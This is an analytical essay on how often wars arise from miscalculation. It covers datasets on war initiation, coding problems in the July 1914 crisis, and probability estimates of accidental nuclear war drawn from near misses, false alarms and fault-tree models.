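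The measure also misses mistakes about how long or hard a war will be. Pottinger and Turpin report that Russian battalions waiting on Ukraine's border in February 2022 carried only a few days' rations, because they had been told to expect an exercise, and that American leaders in 1950 expected their troops home from Korea by Christmas. If a state made such a mistake but eventually won, the measure would count its decision to fight as sound. Howard thought it reasonable to assume that statesmen got a result they didn't expect in at least half of all wars. That is a historian's impression rather than a count, and he distinguished such surprises from wars begun by mistake.

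The pattern may be different for wars that involve great powers. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study by Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray in which initiators won 74 percent of such wars in the nineteenth century and 67 percent in the twentieth. If defeat were a good measure of misperception, great powers and their opponents would seem to judge better than most states when they start wars. But Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) reports, from an earlier dataset of wars involving great and rising powers since 1648, that initiators won only about half and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. The apparent rate of misjudgement therefore depends heavily on whether success means winning the war or achieving its political goals.

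### Miscalculation in cases and in crises

Lebow's new book examines decisions to use force rather than relying on defeat alone as evidence of miscalculation. It covers 88 uses of armed force between states since 1945, including interventions that other researchers don't count as wars, and finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases. Leaders misjudged the other side's strength, resolve or intentions, planned only for the opening stage, or wrongly assumed that force would achieve their aims.

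Lebow accepts that some errors are unavoidable, because leaders sometimes can't know a rival's strength or intentions beforehand. But Lebow also found that leaders often ignored information they needed and had, and that many never seriously weighed what they were likely to lose and gain. Hindsight is a bigger worry for Lebow's finding that failed uses of force almost always involved serious miscalculation, because a researcher who knows that an invasion failed will find it easy to spot the warnings.

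Even a perfect count of misperceptions would not show how many wars they caused, because misperceptions are also common in crises that end peacefully, as the political scientist Jack Levy has pointed out. For example, Israel expected only minor retaliation when it struck Iran's embassy compound in Damascus in April 2024, but Iran responded with hundreds of missiles and drones. The exchange ended without a full-scale war, though Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities fourteen months later.

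Comparing wars with crises that ended peacefully can completely change the conclusion. Suppose that 40 of 400 crises led to war, and that leaders misjudged something important in 30 of those 40. The table uses two invented figures for how often leaders made such errors in the 360 peaceful crises.

| Peaceful crises with a misperception | Chance of war with a misperception | Chance of war without one |
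|---|---|---|
| 252 of 360 (70%) | 11% | 8% |
| 90 of 360 (25%) | 25% | 4% |

Misperception is present in 75 percent of the wars in each row, but it hardly changes the risk of war in the top row and makes war seven times as likely in the bottom row. Lebow's study can't show which row is closer to the truth, because it includes only cases in which states used force.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if leaders are truly uncertain whether a crisis will end in war, some crises with similar uncertainty must end in peace, so uncertainty can't distinguish wars from peaceful crises. Misperception can also prevent a war. Lebow notes that leaders who overestimate a rival's strength or resolve may become more cautious, but the book includes no count of these cases.

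The figure of nearly three-quarters is evidence that leaders who go to war are often wrong about something important. A forecast can't use it as the share of wars that better information would have prevented. To estimate how much the risk of war would fall if leaders were right more often, researchers would need to code crises that ended peacefully with the same care.

The shares below come from different lists and periods, and the categories overlap, so they can't be added together.

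| Definition | Count | Share | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody decided to fight | 0 of 95 wars | 0%, but up to about 3% is plausible | A war with 1,000 deaths usually lasts long enough for someone to decide to continue |
| Officers began the war without their government's approval | At least 1 of 95 | At least 1% | The officers acted deliberately |
| Preemptive | 3 of 95 | 3% | Motives are disputed, and one case widened an existing war |
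| Inadvertent | No accepted count | Unknown | It depends on how likely leaders thought war was |
| Preemptive or preventive | 15 to 26 of 79 | 19–33% | The data can't separate the two |
| Initiator lost | 24 of 79 | 30% | A reasonable gamble can fail |
| Initiator did not win, 1946–1991 | 15 or 16 of 23 | 67% | Draws count as mistakes |
| Leaders miscalculated, since 1945 | About 65 of 88 uses of force | Nearly 75% | There is no comparison with peaceful crises |

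## July 1914 as a test of how causes are coded

The First World War is the standard example of both a war that spread through alliances and a war that nobody wanted. Analysts still cite it to warn that alliances can act as a "conveyor belt" to conflict, though Tertrais (2022), in *Entangling Alliances?*, considers that fear somewhat misplaced today. Historians still disagree about the war's origins, so anyone who codes its cause has to take a side.

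### From Sarajevo to a world war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Five weeks later, five great powers were at war. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* and Van Evera's lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, are the sources for the main decisions described below.

| Date | Who decided what | Treaty | What they believed |
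|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Conspirators killed the archduke with help from Serbia's head of military intelligence | None | Vienna blamed the Serbian government, which had not approved the plot |
| 5–6 July | Germany's emperor, Wilhelm II, and chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, promised Austria-Hungary full support | The pact of 1879 required German help only if Russia attacked | Russia might stay out and Britain probably would (both false) |
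| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to provoke a war by making demands that Serbia would refuse | The same pact | Germany would help (true) |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept | No pact obliged Russia to defend Serbia | The timing would hinder a joint response by France and Russia (they had already agreed to resist) |
| 24–25 July | Russian ministers began war preparations | Russia had a pact with France from 1894 | Russia could mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone (false) |
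| 25 July | Serbia accepted most of the demands | None | Russia would support Serbia (true) |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia | None required it | The war could stay local (false) |
| 29 July | Russia ordered partial mobilisation | None required it | Germany would tolerate this, as its foreign secretary had said (false) |
| 30 July | Russia ordered full mobilisation | None required it | Germany had already begun to mobilise (false) |
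| 1 August | Germany declared war on Russia | The French-Russian pact now applied | Britain might still stay neutral (false) |
| 3 August | Germany declared war on France | France's pact had made it a likely enemy | Belgium might let German troops through (false) |
| 4 August | Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war | A treaty of 1839 guaranteed Belgian neutrality | Britain's cabinet thought it could not stand aside |

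Mobilisation meant calling up reserves and moving them to the frontier, which made each army about two and a half to three times as large. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it could not let Russia mobilise for long without acting. The plan included an immediate attack on the Belgian city of Liège, and Bethmann may not have known about this attack until 31 July.

Early on 30 July, Bethmann suddenly urged Vienna to stop its army in Belgrade and negotiate. Van Evera gives several possible reasons, including Russia's partial mobilisation and a British warning that had reached Berlin the evening before. If the warning changed his mind, an earlier one might have prevented the war. But 1914-1918-online notes that Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had a divided cabinet and feared that a firm promise would make France and Russia more willing to fight.

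### The case that Germany chose war

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a European war and used the assassination to start one. He traced the decision to a "War Council" that the emperor held in December 1912. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate his evidence in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). Trachtenberg notes that almost all historians have abandoned the claim about 1912, and that Fischer later denied having made it.

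The evidence for a preventive motive is much better. Bethmann later called the conflict "in a certain sense" a preventive war, and recalled the army's advice that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. Trachtenberg accepts this but finds similar thinking on the other side. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation.

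Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace but thought war was only days away, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. Copeland's distinction seems right, because a general can welcome the timing of a war without preferring war to peace, and Poincaré's worry dates from after the fighting began.

Lieber (2007) argues in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, expecting it to be long and bloody. Trachtenberg's evidence partly supports the claim that they expected a long war. In 1905 Helmuth von Moltke, who led the German army in 1914, predicted a "long and tedious struggle" against France alone. Yet Germany made few economic preparations and was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces, which is odd for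 a state planning a long war of conquest.

*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". On this account, he wanted Austria-Hungary to win a local war and accepted the danger of a larger one in the hope of splitting Russia, France and Britain. This explains his late change of course on 30 July, but it explains less well why, two days earlier, he had delayed and weakened the German emperor's proposal that Austria-Hungary stop in Belgrade.

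### Shared miscalculation

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifts attention from Germany to the choices of all the governments. Clark writes that there is a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character". He particularly emphasizes Russia's war preparations, which began before Austria-Hungary had rejected Serbia's reply. Trachtenberg agrees that the preparations were dangerous and argues that the Russians knew this, since they tried to keep them secret.

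There is plenty of evidence of miscalculation. Until 29 July, Bethmann thought Russia was probably bluffing. Some Russian ministers hoped that their preparations would deter Germany. *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War* (Lebow 2014) describes a more general error, in which leaders exaggerated the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else.

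But shared errors don't imply equal responsibility. 1914-1918-online argues that Vienna and Berlin created the crisis and the other governments reacted to it. Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed on 7 July that even a humiliating diplomatic defeat for Serbia would be worthless, so better information about Serbia's willingness to compromise would probably not have stopped them.

### Mobilisation plans and the belief in attack

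Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, blames the war on a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for the defenders being in trenches and the attackers being in the open.

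If attack is easy, a small head start can decide a war, so each state has a reason to mobilise before its rival. The political scientist Jack Snyder traced the offensive plans to biases in how the French, German and Russian militaries planned. Van Evera thought that by 30 July, full mobilisation by Germany, Russia or France would have been enough to start the war, even if the other two had stopped.

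Lieber rejects this explanation because he thinks German leaders neither misjudged modern war nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that scholars used 1914 both to develop and to test the theory that offensive advantages cause war. When he looked at Europe since 1648, wars seemed less frequent in periods when attackers had a greater advantage. That counts against the general theory, but less against Van Evera's account of 1914, which concerns a false belief about who had the advantage.

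Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables took control away from political leaders. Russia's full mobilisation did cut short the negotiations, he says, but governments had become interested in negotiating only because military preparations had made the danger real. They were using the risk of war to pressure one another. Political aims also sometimes overrode military ones. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor.

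### Accidental, inadvertent, preventive or preemptive?

The war was not accidental, because governments decided to fight at every stage. Whether it was inadvertent depends on which war one means and what German leaders wanted. Van Evera separates the readings by how they rank the possible outcomes, which gives the following classification:

| View of German aims | War with Serbia | War with Russia and France | War with Britain as well |
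|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated risk (Jarausch) | Deliberate | Inadvertent | Inadvertent |
| Moderate followers of Fischer | Deliberate | Deliberate | Inadvertent |
| Copeland | Deliberate | Deliberate | Deliberate |

Even the label "inadvertent" in the middle column of the first row is doubtful. Van Evera reports that most German leaders saw about an even chance of war with Russia, so it is hard to say that they did not expect it. The label fits British entry better, because most of them thought Britain would stay out.

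"Preventive" is the best label for Germany's part in the war, since its leaders feared that Russia would grow stronger over the next few years. It also fits Austria-Hungary, whose foreign minister wanted to act before its enemies gained strength.

"Preemptive" fits less well, although Reiter includes the war on his short list of preemptive wars. Van Evera counts Russia's mobilisation as preemptive because Russia was trying to mobilise before Germany did. A definition that requires a first strike would exclude it, because Germany attacked first. But Germany's leaders probably did not fear an attack within hours, since early in the afternoon of 30 July they put off their decision on mobilisation until the next day, partly in the hope that Russia would mobilise first and take the blame.

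### Who was entangled or entrapped?

The alliances had survived several earlier crises. Mulligan notes in *First World War* that the 44 years before 1914 were Europe's longest period of great-power peace until the end of the Cold War. The alliances alone therefore can't explain why war came in 1914, but they help explain why it spread.

Germany was a willing partner in the war rather than an entrapped ally. It can look entrapped because Austria-Hungary asked for its support before taking the risk, but Germany encouraged its ally, pressed it to declare war before mediation could succeed, and then declared war on Russia five days before Austria-Hungary did. The case for entrapment is strongest on Jarausch's reading, and even then Bethmann had helped to create the danger.

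Russia had no defence pact with Serbia, so a rule that requires a treaty would not count Russia as entangled. A broader rule might, because Russian leaders cared about their standing in the Balkans and felt a duty to fellow Slavs. Serbia may also have refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials investigate the murder because it expected Russian help. But it had reason to refuse anyway, since the investigation might have exposed its intelligence chief.

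France is the clearest case of an alliance bringing a state into the war. It had little direct interest in Serbia, but Germany expected France to help Russia and planned to attack France first. French leaders might still have fought without a treaty, because a Russian defeat would have left them to face Germany alone.

Britain had no defence pact with France or Russia. Its understandings with them settled colonial disputes and left it free to stay out of a war. The guarantee to Belgium gave Grey the argument he needed to win over the cabinet, but British leaders also feared a German victory, so the guarantee was probably only part of the cause of Britain's entry.

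Italy and Romania had defensive treaties with Austria-Hungary and Germany, but both stayed neutral at first. They could argue that the treaties didn't apply because their allies had started the war. A study that ignores treaty terms would count their neutrality as two broken promises, while one that checks the terms might count none. Italy joined the war against its former allies in 1915, and Romania did the same in 1916.

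### How one war changes the shares

Great powers have fought on opposite sides in ten interstate wars since 1816, based on the Correlates of War dates for great-power status. These are the Crimean War (1853), the War of Italian Unification (1859), the Austro-Prussian War (1866), the Franco-Prussian War (1870), the Russo-Japanese War (1904), the First World War, two Soviet-Japanese border wars (1938 and 1939), the Second World War and the Korean War.

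The ten wars come to about five per century, compared with the two per century used earlier for the starting range. Leaving out the five that ended within a year gives about 2.6 per century. But short wars also count in the ten-year question, so the earlier figure of two may be too low.

Suppose that only one of the other nine wars, the Second World War, had an alliance cause, because Britain and France entered it after promising to defend Poland. Suppose also that none of the nine was inadvertent. Both assumptions are disputable, but they show how much the count for each cause depends on how 1914 is coded.

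| Cause and list | If 1914 does not count | If 1914 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, all ten wars | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Alliance, five longer wars | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Inadvertent, all ten wars | 0 of 10 (0%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Inadvertent, five longer wars | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Counting the First World War as an alliance war doubles the alliance share on either list. Among all 95 interstate wars, the same decision would move the share by only about one percentage point. Weighting wars by deaths would make the results even more sensitive to this decision, because the First World War accounts for roughly a third of the battle deaths in the ten great-power wars.

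The Jeffreys prior reduces the effect of how 1914 is coded but doesn't remove it. Across all ten wars, the estimated inadvertent share is 4.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 11) if 1914 doesn't count as inadvertent and 13.6 percent (1.5 ÷ 11) if it does. If the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years is 12 percent, the middle of the earlier range, inadvertent war contributes about 0.5 percentage points in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

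A forecaster who is unsure whether the war of 1914 was inadvertent can count it as a fraction. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it was would add 0.4 to the count of inadvertent wars. The estimated share is then 0.9 ÷ 11, or about 8 percent, which adds about one percentage point to the ten-year risk.

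## What near misses and false alarms add to the count

No nuclear war has begun by mistake, so analysts can't estimate the risk by counting such wars. The record of conventional wars helps only a little, because most of them took place before missiles could reach another continent in half an hour. Analysts therefore study near misses, such as false alarms in warning systems, and ask how easily they could have led to war.

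### Two lists of incidents

The best-known list of near misses comes from Chatham House, a British policy institute. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which, in their view, misjudgement or misperception nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. They leave out accidents with the weapons. They also leave out the 1961 Berlin crisis, because the evidence suggests that strategic hedging on both sides drove it rather than misperception.

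*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses a much looser rule and lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war.

| How nuclear war might have begun | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation of a war or crisis | 29 | Taiwan Strait, 1958 |
| Inadvertent escalation | 5 | Soviet submarine B-59, 1962 |
| Unauthorised, terrorist or accidental explosion | 11 | Two bombs fall on North Carolina, 1961 |
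| False alarm | 15 | Soviet satellite warning, 1983 |

One of the 29 is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. Some of the others were a long way from war, such as an attempt by the Islamic State group to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist. Yet the list has no separate entry for one of the more alarming cases in the Chatham House report. On 27 October 1962 an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the United States sent up fighters with nuclear missiles to escort it home.

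Experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, so Baum and colleagues don't grade them by closeness. They contrast the Chatham House report with a 2017 article by Bruno Tertrais, who argued that no incident since the Second World War had come close.

### How two incidents ended

On that same day in 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The American crews did not know the submarine carried nuclear weapons. Washington had told Moscow about the practice charges, but Lewis and colleagues report that nobody told the submarine commanders. B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for instructions, and the submarine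 surfaced.

Accounts differ on how close this came to a nuclear attack. In one, Arkhipov vetoed a launch that two other officers wanted. Baum and colleagues also cite the submarine's communications officer, who said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain but that the crew never came close to firing on purpose. Sources even disagree on whether the officers could fire without an order from Moscow.

The other incident began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors immediately. They would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov reported a false alarm instead. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the system couldn't pick out any missile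 trails. Another 15 to 20 minutes passed before it was clear that he was right. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on. That would not necessarily have led to war. His superiors would have had the same reasons for doubt, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up could also have judged the alarm false. A fair estimate of the danger in 1983 has to include the chances that Petrov would report an attack, that his superiors would believe it and that they would then order a launch.

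### Why the number of incidents hardly matters

It is tempting to skip this work and simply count. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of wars and two to the number of incidents. If 60 incidents in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 led to no war, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 62. There were 0.82 incidents a year, so the chance of war is 0.82 ÷ 62, or 1.3 percent a year. (Removing the Second World War from the list barely changes this.)

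| List | Incidents in 73 years | Chance of war per incident | Chance of war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House cases | 13 | 1 in 15 | 1.2% |
| False alarms among the 60 | 15 | 1 in 17 | 1.2% |
| All 60 | 60 | 1 in 62 | 1.3% |
| An invented longer list | 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1.4% |

A longer list makes incidents look more common but each one less dangerous, and the two effects almost cancel out. With n incidents, the yearly chance is n ÷ (n + 2) ÷ 73, which approaches 1 in 73 as n grows. Applying Laplace's rule to the 73 peaceful years, without counting any incidents, gives 1 in 75, which is also 1.3 percent.

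The choice of statistical rule affects the estimate more than the choice of list does. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year for every row of the table.

Analysts can detect a change in the risk of war by counting incidents, but to learn how large the risk was, they have to grade the incidents by how close each came to war.

### Hellman's chain of probabilities

In July 2000 a Concorde crashed after a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and caused a fire. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses this crash to show what we can learn from near misses. No Concorde had crashed before, but the aircraft's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the chances of the remaining steps, from leak to fire and from fire to crash, using data on other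 aircraft.

In 2008, Hellman applied the same idea to nuclear war. He multiplied four numbers to estimate the yearly risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The inputs below are as Baum and colleagues report them.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could cause such a crisis | 0.06 a year | Three events in 50 years |
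| The event leads to a crisis | 33% | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

The result is 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman later gave a range of 1 to 50 percent for the third step, which would reduce the low end of the annual estimate to 0.002 percent.

The number of initial events cancels out here too. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, give a rate of one crisis every 50 years, and the rate would be the same if Hellman had found ten events and still one crisis. He has since merged the first two steps into a single estimate of how often major crises occur. All the uncertainty about what happens in a crisis lies in the last two steps, for which there are no data. Hellman suggests using war games that ended badly, but their players know that nobody will die.

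Hellman later estimated the risk of a major nuclear war by any route at about 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He argued that 10 percent was too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and that 0.1 percent was too low. At 0.1 percent, civilisation would last about a thousand years on average and go through some 15 crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and he thought at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

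The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on how dangerous each crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year, and Bundy's imply 0.015 percent. If each of the 15 crises carried the risk Bundy estimated, the chance of getting through all of them without a nuclear exchange would be 86 percent. Even Kennedy's odds imply less than 1 percent a year, so Hellman's central estimate can be right only if other routes, such as smaller crises or false alarms in calm periods, add substantial risk.

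### Lundgren's graded mishaps

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, starts from a list of twenty mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, and doubles that number to allow for incidents on the more secretive Soviet side. He then weights each type of mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack, and estimates how likely war would have been after such a mistake.

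| Type of mishap | Number × weight | Chance that a mistake leads to war |
|---|---|---|
| During a crisis | 40 × 1 = 40 | 30% |
| Outside a crisis | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 10% |
| False missile warning when forces may launch on warning | 8 × 5 = 40 | 13–76% |

Launch on warning means firing missiles before the enemy's arrive, so that an attack can't destroy them on the ground. Lundgren gives a high weight to warnings that could trigger such a launch because leaders would have 15 minutes or less to check them. He knows of only six but counts one, the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, as three because it lasted 11 days and Soviet leaders feared it might conceal a real attack.

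Lundgren first assumes a 10 percent chance of a mistake for each unit of weight. Counting one mistake in 100 units then lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Combining the steps gives a 34.9 percent chance of nuclear war by mishap during the 44 years of the Cold War, or about 1 percent a year.

The one mistake is the Petrov incident. Lundgren counts it as a failure of the Soviet system, which produced a false warning that its own rules required Petrov to treat as real. Without this incident, the estimate drops from 34.9 to 14.6 percent, which is about 0.4 percent a year.

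Lundgren codes the Petrov incident as a false alarm mistaken for an enemy attack, which is odd because Petrov was responsible for judging the warning and judged it correctly. Lundgren's defence is that Petrov succeeded by breaking the rules, and another officer might have followed them. That is a good reason to count the incident as a fraction of a mistake, which would put the estimate between 14.6 and 34.9 percent.

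Other assumptions matter as much. Lundgren combined the risk from mishaps with the risk that a crisis would lead directly to war, and got a total of 44.3 percent for the Cold War. Halving or doubling seven of the inputs, all in the same direction, moved that total as low as 7.3 percent or as high as 91.2 percent.

### A fault tree for false alarms

Engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for example at a nuclear power plant. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built one for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that begins when one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They based it on the procedure at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, and assumed that Russia's is similar.

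An alarm from one type of sensor, such as a satellite, leads to a first conference of officers. If a different type, such as radar, confirms it, they hold a threat assessment conference. If the evidence still looks convincing, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In the model, a single alarm can reach the president during a crisis if nobody can explain it in time.

This procedure worked in November 1979, when NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario. Radar and satellites showed no attack, and the officers ended their threat assessment conference after six minutes.

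| Step | Input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conference | None or two a year | The same records |
| Alarm reaches the leader | Falls as harmless conferences accumulate | No known American case |
| Leader launches in a calm period | 33% on average | One Russian case, in 1995 |
| Leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |
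| A crisis begins | Most likely 2% a year | Hellman's estimate |

In the 1995 case, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Russian satellites found no other launches, and the alert ended.

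Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. If leaders might launch even in calm periods, the median risk of nuclear war is 0.9 percent a year and the average is 2 percent. If they would launch only in a crisis, the median is 0.3 percent and the average is 1 percent. The 90 percent ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 7 percent in the first case and 0.001 to 5 percent in the second.

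The weakest input is the 33 percent chance that a leader launches in a calm period. Laplace's rule gives this figure for one case without a launch, so it mostly reflects a lack of data. A president who has no reason to expect a war, and whose submarines could retaliate later, is surely less likely than that to launch. If the true figure were 3 percent, the calm-period risk would be about a tenth as large.

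The number of alarms also partly cancels out in this model. If a country has held 32 threat assessment conferences in 37 years and none reached the leader, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 34 chance that the next one will. At that rate of conferences, the risk is 2.5 percent a year. With half as many conferences, the chance for the next one rises to 1 in 18, but the yearly risk falls only to 2.4 percent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that fewer false alarms therefore reduce their estimate less than one would expect.

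The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to check an alarm. That comparison depends less on the doubtful launch probability, which is the same before and after the change.

### Why the estimates cluster around 1 percent

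| Estimate | Route to nuclear war | Per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A crisis like Cuba | None given | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Any | About 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Lundgren | Mishaps in the Cold War | 1.0% | 0.1–3.4% |
| Lundgren, without Petrov | Mishaps in the Cold War | 0.4% | None given |
| Barrett and colleagues | False alarms at any time | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Barrett and colleagues | False alarms in a crisis only | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

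The three methods that give estimates near 1 percent are not independent, so their agreement does not strongly confirm the figure. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. All three methods also fill gaps in the data with broad assumptions, then lower the result because no war has happened in several decades. Laplace's rule also combines a broad assumption with the years without war, and it gives 1.3 percent without grading any incidents.

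The absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't test the models very well either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one would count against a model only if it put the risk above 8 percent a year, so a model that predicted 0.01 percent would also pass.

### Are such numbers meaningful?

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary written after Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, argues that analysts should not put a number on the chance of nuclear use at all. Some had put it at 10 to 25 percent. It quotes the economist Alain Enthoven, who told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

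Brookings mainly argues that the estimates are personal opinions and nobody can show which is right. Kennedy and Bundy had much the same information in 1962, yet Kennedy's estimate was at least 33 times Bundy's. A team of skilled forecasters would not solve the problem, because they would need a good base rate to start from. Brookings also warns that public threats push estimates up, while the private efforts that reduce the danger stay hidden. It recommends identifying the paths that could lead to nuclear use and making each less likely or less rewarding, without assigning probabilities.

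Seth Baum, who helped compile the 60 incidents, had already answered a similar objection from Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency. Baum agreed, but said people can still state a subjective probability and update it as evidence arrives.

Brookings rightly criticises figures such as 16.8 percent as far too precise. But governments still have to compare these risks. Keeping missiles on high alert may deter an attack but also makes a mistaken launch more likely, so choosing an alert level requires judging which danger is greater. Stating that judgement as a wide numerical range at least lets others see and challenge it. Hidden restraint is a good reason to distrust estimates made during a crisis, but it matters less for models of false alarms, which don't rely on public threats.

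### Incidents that remain secret

Much of what analysts know about near misses and false alarms comes from the United States, which has released more records than other nuclear powers. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of the American incidents. Even the American record is limited, because NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Lewis and colleagues found little about China or North Korea and warn against taking the lack of information as a sign of safety.

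A single secret incident that came very close to war could change the estimated yearly risk a lot, while a thousand glitches that operators dismissed within seconds would hardly change it, because of the cancellation described above. The Petrov incident became public only years later, and including it more than doubles Lundgren's estimate. The story of the nuclear torpedo on B-59 did not emerge until 2002. Disclosure can also lower an estimate, as when the submarine's communications officer disputed how close the crew had come to firing.

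Governments have more reason to hide serious failures than trivial ones, so the missing cases probably make the past look somewhat safer than it was.

### Has the danger fallen?

There are good reasons to think a mistaken launch is less likely now than in 1983. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads, and Baum and colleagues expect technical faults to become rarer as equipment improves. Lundgren goes further, assuming that if the Cold War had lasted another 22 years, experience would have eliminated the risk from false missile warnings outside crises.

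That assumption looks too optimistic. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear missiles across the country, apparently without its crew's knowledge, and in 2010 launch officers lost contact with 50 missiles for 45 minutes. Both incidents show that mature nuclear forces still make surprising errors, though neither was a false alarm. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a missile warning. A correction followed 38 minutes later.

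Political tension probably matters more than equipment, because it affects whether leaders believe an alarm. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues could say that the United States and Russia were not actively threatening each other with war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made it much less safe to assume such calm.

China's move towards launch on warning could add to the danger. In Lundgren's model, the chance of mishaps causing a nuclear war during the Cold War would have been 18 percent if neither superpower had ever been ready to launch on warning, and 71 percent if both always had been. That is roughly a sixfold difference in yearly risk. Much of the difference comes from Lundgren's decision to give false missile warnings five times the weight of other mishaps in a crisis, so the finding that launch on warning raises the risk is more believable than the estimate of how much.

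New warning systems may be especially unreliable. In 1960 a recently built American radar system detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The Soviet satellite system had been running for only a few months when it gave a false alarm in 1983. The operators of China's system may have to learn from similar errors of their own, though they can also study these earlier ones.

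A country that can launch on warning has less reason to fear a surprise attack, so it may stay calmer in a crisis. But missiles on submarines offer the same reassurance without forcing anyone to decide in minutes. On balance, the move probably raises the risk of a mistaken launch, though by much less than a factor of six, because it affects only one country's forces.

### A rough estimate for the next ten years

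A simpler calculation isolates the uncertain step, which is whether a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Since about 1975, when the warning procedures in the fault tree took shape, one false alarm is known to have made a leader consider an immediate launch. With the Jeffreys prior, one case in 51 years gives about a 3 percent chance a year of another. If a leader in that position has a 1 to 10 percent chance of launching, the risk of such a launch is 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year.

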